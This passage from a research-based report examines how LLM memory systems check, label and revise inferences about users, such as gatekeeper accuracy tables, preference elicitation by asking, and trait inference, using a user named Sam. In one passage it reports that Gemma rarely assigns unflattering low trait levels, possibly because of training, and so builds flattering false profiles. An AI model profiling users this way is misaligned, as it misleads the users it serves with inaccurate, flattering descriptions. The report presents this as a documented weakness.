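Three models then acted as gatekeepers, deciding which of the 391 entries with settled labels to store. Of these entries, 313 had support and 78 didn't. Each model judged the entries with the citations alone, with the wider history, and with the wider history plus an explicit list of obligations. An ideal gatekeeper would store all of the supported entries and none of the unsupported ones.

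| Gatekeeper | What it received | Unsupported entries stored | Supported entries stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Citations | 84.6% | 90.4% |
| | Wider history | 80.8% | 90.1% |
| | Wider history and obligations | 76.9% | 90.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Citations | 66.7% | 83.7% |
| | Wider history | 76.9% | 97.1% |
| | Wider history and obligations | 59.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Citations | 83.3% | 94.6% |
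| | Wider history | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| | Wider history and obligations | 88.5% | 97.4% |

More history helped all three models keep the true entries whose citations were incomplete. Gemma stored 58.0 percent of those entries when given the citations alone and 95.5 percent when given the wider history. But Gemma and Llama also accepted more of the unsupported entries. Qwen accepted fewer, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

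Even the best result is modest. Without a gatekeeper, about 20 percent of the stored entries would lack support. Gemma with the list of obligations would reduce that to about 14 percent, and would also reject 19 true entries. A check like this is worth having, but telling users that the system verified an entry would give them very little assurance.

Splitting an entry into separate facts can make a check miss more of the unsupported links between them. In a controlled set of 512 entries, Qwen detected 60.8 percent of unsupported links when it judged each entry whole, but only 16.5 percent when it judged the facts one at a time. Gemma and Llama detected none when judging the facts one at a time. Splitting removes the link, since "the user moved" and "the user has a new job" are both true and neither contains the false "because". The claim-by-claim audit of Sam's summary works because "older",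 "European" and "woman" are each false or unsupported on their own. An auditor should also list every "because", "for" and "since" as a claim.

Plausible evidence led the gatekeepers to accept false links. Liu and Zhao wrote 70 sets of matched examples with the evidence either in one place or spread across the conversation. When it was spread out, Qwen caught only 8.6 percent of the invalid entries by judging them whole and 11.4 percent by using the list of obligations. Replacing the plausible but insufficient passages with irrelevant ones of similar length cut false acceptance from 65–88 percent to 0–10 percent, so long histories and distant evidence can't explain the failures by themselves.

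Repeated cues, such as several requests about one scarf, could therefore make "is a woman" look better supported to a gatekeeper. A gatekeeper that associates scarves with women, as the summarizer does, might accept the line even if the scarf came up only once.

The person who checked the judge model in Sun and colleagues' study found that nearly all the claims it called stereotypes were over-inference. This is the closest available evidence that a gatekeeper could catch such claims, but the judge labeled finished answers, and nobody used its labels to block lines from a summary. The model that writes the summary is a poorer choice of gatekeeper because self-audits have had mixed results.

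### What strict checks throw away

Developers who add more checks may make the gatekeepers reject more valid entries. Liu and Zhao asked the gatekeepers to confirm two or four extra facts along with an entry. The extra facts were true, the history supported them, and the entry itself didn't change. With four extra facts, acceptance of valid entries fell from 97.4 to 35.5 percent for Llama and from 93.3 to 2.6 percent for Gemma, but only from 99.4 to 98.1 percent for Qwen.

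Each check adds a chance of a mistaken "no", so a system that requires every answer to be "yes" can reject nearly everything. A developer who wants to add a check should first measure how many good lines it removes.

Losing a true entry can do as much damage as storing a distorted one. In 39 test pairs, Liu and Zhao gave a model the correct memory, a distorted version or nothing. Compared with the correct memory, the distorted version raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points. Removing the memory raised the rate by 93 to more than 99 points on questions that only that memory could answer.

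Those questions were built around the missing entry, so the results show what happens when an entry matters, not how often it does. Few questions depend on whether Sam is European, while a nut allergy would affect many recipes. It makes sense to set a higher standard for including an inferred identity than for including something the person plainly said, because wrongly deleting an allergy is far more dangerous than wrongly deleting a nationality.

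### Keeping guesses open to revision

If an inferred line is useful but too weakly supported to state as fact, a system can store it as a hypothesis that needs more evidence before it influences answers widely. Tenure leaves "exploratory" beliefs out of the short description of the user that it adds to every request. It includes "inferred" preferences, so the protection depends on which label the model assigns.

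*QUMem* (2026) separates facts, preferences and broader tendencies. In its example, joining a swimming club is a fact, wanting a supportive class is a preference, and choosing low-pressure exercise is a tendency. A system that stores these separately can delete the tendency if the person signs up for a race and still keep the fact about the club. But QUMem prompts its model to extract all three types from every episode, which may lead the model to infer a tendency from a single visit to a pool, when that is too little evidence for one.

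HabitusMem has a status field to distinguish changes that would look the same if the system only lowered its confidence in a record. Sam might write "the pattern was for my grandmother", which corrects the record. Sam might start choosing longer answers, which changes a preference without making the old record false. Or Sam might ask the system to stop mentioning an injury that is still real.

PreCoMem's rubric assigns a confidence score of 0.65 to an ordinary statement by the user and 0.70 to a very specific one. The designers chose these scores rather than measuring them, so an answering model shouldn't read 0.65 as a 35 percent chance that the user was wrong. *HabitusMem* likewise warns that its model's word probabilities aren't calibrated probabilities that a claim is true. It adds that citing an old observation in a record doesn't make it a new one, and the same rule should apply to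 Sam's follow-up question about yarn.

A hypothesis is most likely to turn into a stated fact when a model rewrites it. Liu and Zhao followed memories through repeated rounds of extraction and merging, and recorded how often the text changed an event's status, for example from planned or uncertain to real. The share of entries with such a change rose from 15.8 percent at the start to 78.1 percent by the fourth round with Gemma, and from 12.0 to 92.6 percent with Qwen. The set of entries and some settings also varied between rounds, so repetition may not explain the whole increase. Still, a word like "probably" is unlikely to survive if a model has to copy it correctly in every round.

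A program can preserve the label "inferred" better than a model can, by storing it in a separate field and copying that field unchanged when a model edits the line. The system can also rebuild the summary from the user's original choices from time to time, so that wording in an old summary isn't treated as evidence for the new one. To do this, the system has to keep those choices, and so stores more personal data than the summary contains.

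### Asking instead of guessing

A developer can also avoid some guesses by asking the person. Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, tested how well this works with simulated users. Each user had a question and one to three preferences hidden from the assistant, such as avoiding spicy food on a trip to Mumbai. The assistant could ask one question per turn, for up to ten turns. After each turn it wrote an answer, and the conversation ended when a judge model found that the answer satisfied every preference.

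The table gives the results for GPT-4o mini. Each success rate comes from ten users and three runs, and a failure counts as ten questions in the averages.

| Topic | One hidden preference | Average questions | Three hidden preferences | Average questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 100% | 1.8 | 93% | 3.6 |
| Personal finance | 83% | 4.3 | 87% | 5.6 |
| Pet ownership | 87% | 4.6 | 70% | 5.6 |
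| Restaurants | 90% | 2.8 | 40% | 7.4 |
| Shopping | 63% | 6.2 | 27% | 8.5 |

In the Mumbai conversation, the choice of questions affected how soon the spicy food came up. It came up in response to GPT-4o mini's third question, which was about dietary restrictions. Qwen2.5 7B's first questions were about regions, dishes and festivals, and the spicy food didn't come up until its fifth. A broad question about restrictions would have been a better start for both models.

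The study can't show how much the questions improved the answers, because it didn't test assistants that asked none. Some medical answers might have satisfied the user anyway. The judge, GPT-4o, is another weakness, since it followed its instructions in only 74 percent of conversations, according to ratings by a panel of three other models. Tsaknakis and colleagues report that the assistants often learned a preference and then ignored it or applied it only partly. An assistant that asks Sam about experience with weights could still ignore the reply.

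Their simulated users always knew what they wanted, but real people often don't. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. All 25 needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature before they could state a preference. People went on to state a preference 85 percent of the time after asking for examples and 75 percent of the time after asking for an explanation.

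Saracay and colleagues then simulated 300 shoppers like this, 100 each for clothes, movies and books, and gave five models up to five turns with each shopper. The models found most of the right products when they were given the shopper's complete preferences in advance, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3 percent of the time. When it had to learn the preferences through conversation, the shopper ended up with the right product only 27.6 percent of the time. No model exceeded 56 percent in these conversations for any type of product.

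The models asked plenty of questions, typically between 6.5 and 9.5 per conversation. The clothes shoppers had formed about 11 percent of the preferences that mattered for their product at the start, and 31 to 54 percent by the end. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm what shoppers had already told it, and none of the models regularly explained technical features. When the researchers replaced the models' product descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36 to 46 percent, so showing people something to react to can be more useful than asking another question.

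In this test at least, shoppers' past ratings and purchases were a poor substitute for asking them questions. The researchers also gave this history to two models and describe the benefit as minimal, but both models did worse with it. Averaged over the three types of product, the success rate fell from 36 to 24 percent for GPT-4.1 mini and from 19 to 13 percent for gpt-oss-120b, an open model.

For Sam's plan, the system would only have to ask, "Have you lifted weights before?" Asking about Sam's age and gender would be more intrusive and less useful, because a 68-year-old woman may have lifted for decades. The system can store Sam's reply as stated instead of guessing "new to weights".

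People can also review lines that a model has written. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), one participant argued that memory "should be user-edited, no need for the LLM to refine". That would prevent many false lines, but users would have to maintain the profile themselves. The interviews also suggest that people find it hard to manage information that the system inferred about them.

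### The case for making inferences

The best argument against these limits is that people ask about things their stated preferences don't cover, such as what to do on a Saturday in an unfamiliar city. A friend would make a good guess from what they know of the person, but a system that doesn't generalize gives everyone the same suggestions.

*PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for this view. The study used the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). A model received five of a user's preferences and had to pick which of four answers the user would want to a question on another subject. None of the preferences revealed the answer. The study used an existing set of questions, PrefEval, and a new one that covers high and low levels of each trait equally. The results for the new set are from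 Gemma 3 4B, a small model.

| Preferences the model received | Correct on PrefEval | Correct on the new questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 25.8% |
| Five that reflect various traits | 67.5% | 29.3% |
| Five that reflect the trait relevant to the question | 82.5% | 63.0% |
| The relevant ones plus some that don't match | 72.9% | 61.8% |

With relevant preferences, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 99.3 percent of the new questions correctly. Someone who avoids parties and small talk probably wants a quieter Saturday, and a model can infer that without being told. On PrefEval, even preferences that reflected various traits raised accuracy by 21 points, though Zhao and colleagues call this a slight improvement. A developer who bans all inference would lose gains like these.

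The gains would probably be smaller with real people. Zhao and colleagues generated the new preferences and the correct answers around the same traits, then discarded examples that didn't fit, so the people in the dataset are as consistent as the theory requires. It is somewhat reassuring that fifteen human annotators approved of the intended answer 91 percent of the time when they judged questions that matched their own dominant traits.

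The best results also depend on someone telling the system which preferences are relevant. When a standard search tool had to find them, accuracy was 30.3 percent. Training the tool to match traits raised accuracy to 43.0 percent, still far below the 63.0 percent reached when the system was told which preferences were relevant.

The results favor storing a user's choices over storing a description of the user. Adding correct trait labels to the preferences raised Gemma's accuracy from 63.0 to 76.0 percent, so a good description can help. With the labels alone, accuracy was 37.8 percent. In Ryan and colleagues' method, examples of a user's choices also helped more than a persona.

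Gemma was also bad at inferring the traits from people's preferences. It recognized high levels of every trait but only 0 to 40 percent of the low levels. Its overall accuracy was 54.5 percent, while a model that always chose the high level of the right trait would score 50 percent. Zhao and colleagues suspect that training makes models less likely to assign traits that sound unflattering. A person who likes routine could then get a profile that describes them as adventurous. A search for group stereotypes would miss this kind of false guess.

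None of this supports guessing Sam's gender. PACIFIC generalizes from a person's choices to other choices and doesn't test demographic descriptions. In Ryan and colleagues' tests, even users' real demographics added little or nothing, so guesses about them are unlikely to be worth the risk, at least for predicting which answer someone will prefer.

For other inferences, a developer has to weigh the cost of a mistake against the nuisance of a question. Let $p$ be the chance that a guess is wrong, $L$ the harm from acting on it when it is wrong, and $q$ the cost of asking. If the person can answer reliably, asking is better when

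$$p \times L > q.$$

If a guess has a 25 percent chance of being wrong, asking the user is worthwhile when a bad answer would be more than four times as bad for them as having to answer a question. That is probably true for a weightlifting plan but probably not for a joke. If a system guesses from group patterns, however, the users who don't fit the stereotype get the bad answers repeatedly, so a developer should calculate the harm to them separately rather than rely on the average for all users.

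### Sam's summary under the rules

The longer padded summary of Sam contained twelve claims. Under these rules, the system would store six lines and one open question:

| Line | Status | Evidence | Where to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about a knitting pattern | Stated | Request 1 | Crafts |
| Asked for a bread recipe | Stated | Request 2 | Baking |
| Asked for a weightlifting plan | Stated | Request 3 | Exercise |
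| May prefer brief answers | Inferred | Choice 1 | Any topic, until other choices contradict it |
| May prefer metric units | Inferred | Choice 2 | Anything with measurements |
| May prefer advice without praise | Inferred | Choice 3 | Exercise |
| Experience with weights | Unknown | None | Ask before writing a plan |

"Older", "European", "woman", "bakes every weekend" and "has grandchildren" are gone, and so is the pronoun "she". "New to weights" has become a question.

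The evidence column contains only reference numbers for a reason. If the answering model received "chose the shorter of two knitting answers" with every request, the provenance record would bring the knitting back into the weightlifting plan. With a number, Sam or an auditor can open the original choice, and the answering model receives only what it needs. The next time Sam asks about weights, it would get this:

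> The user has asked for a weightlifting plan before. They may prefer brief answers, metric units and advice without praise. Their experience with weights is unknown, so ask about it before suggesting a plan.

This description is duller than the "older European woman". If the woman in Lyon is a beginner, she now has to answer a question before she gets the plan that a lucky guess would have given her immediately. The man in Melbourne has to answer it too, but he no longer gets a plan meant for somebody else.
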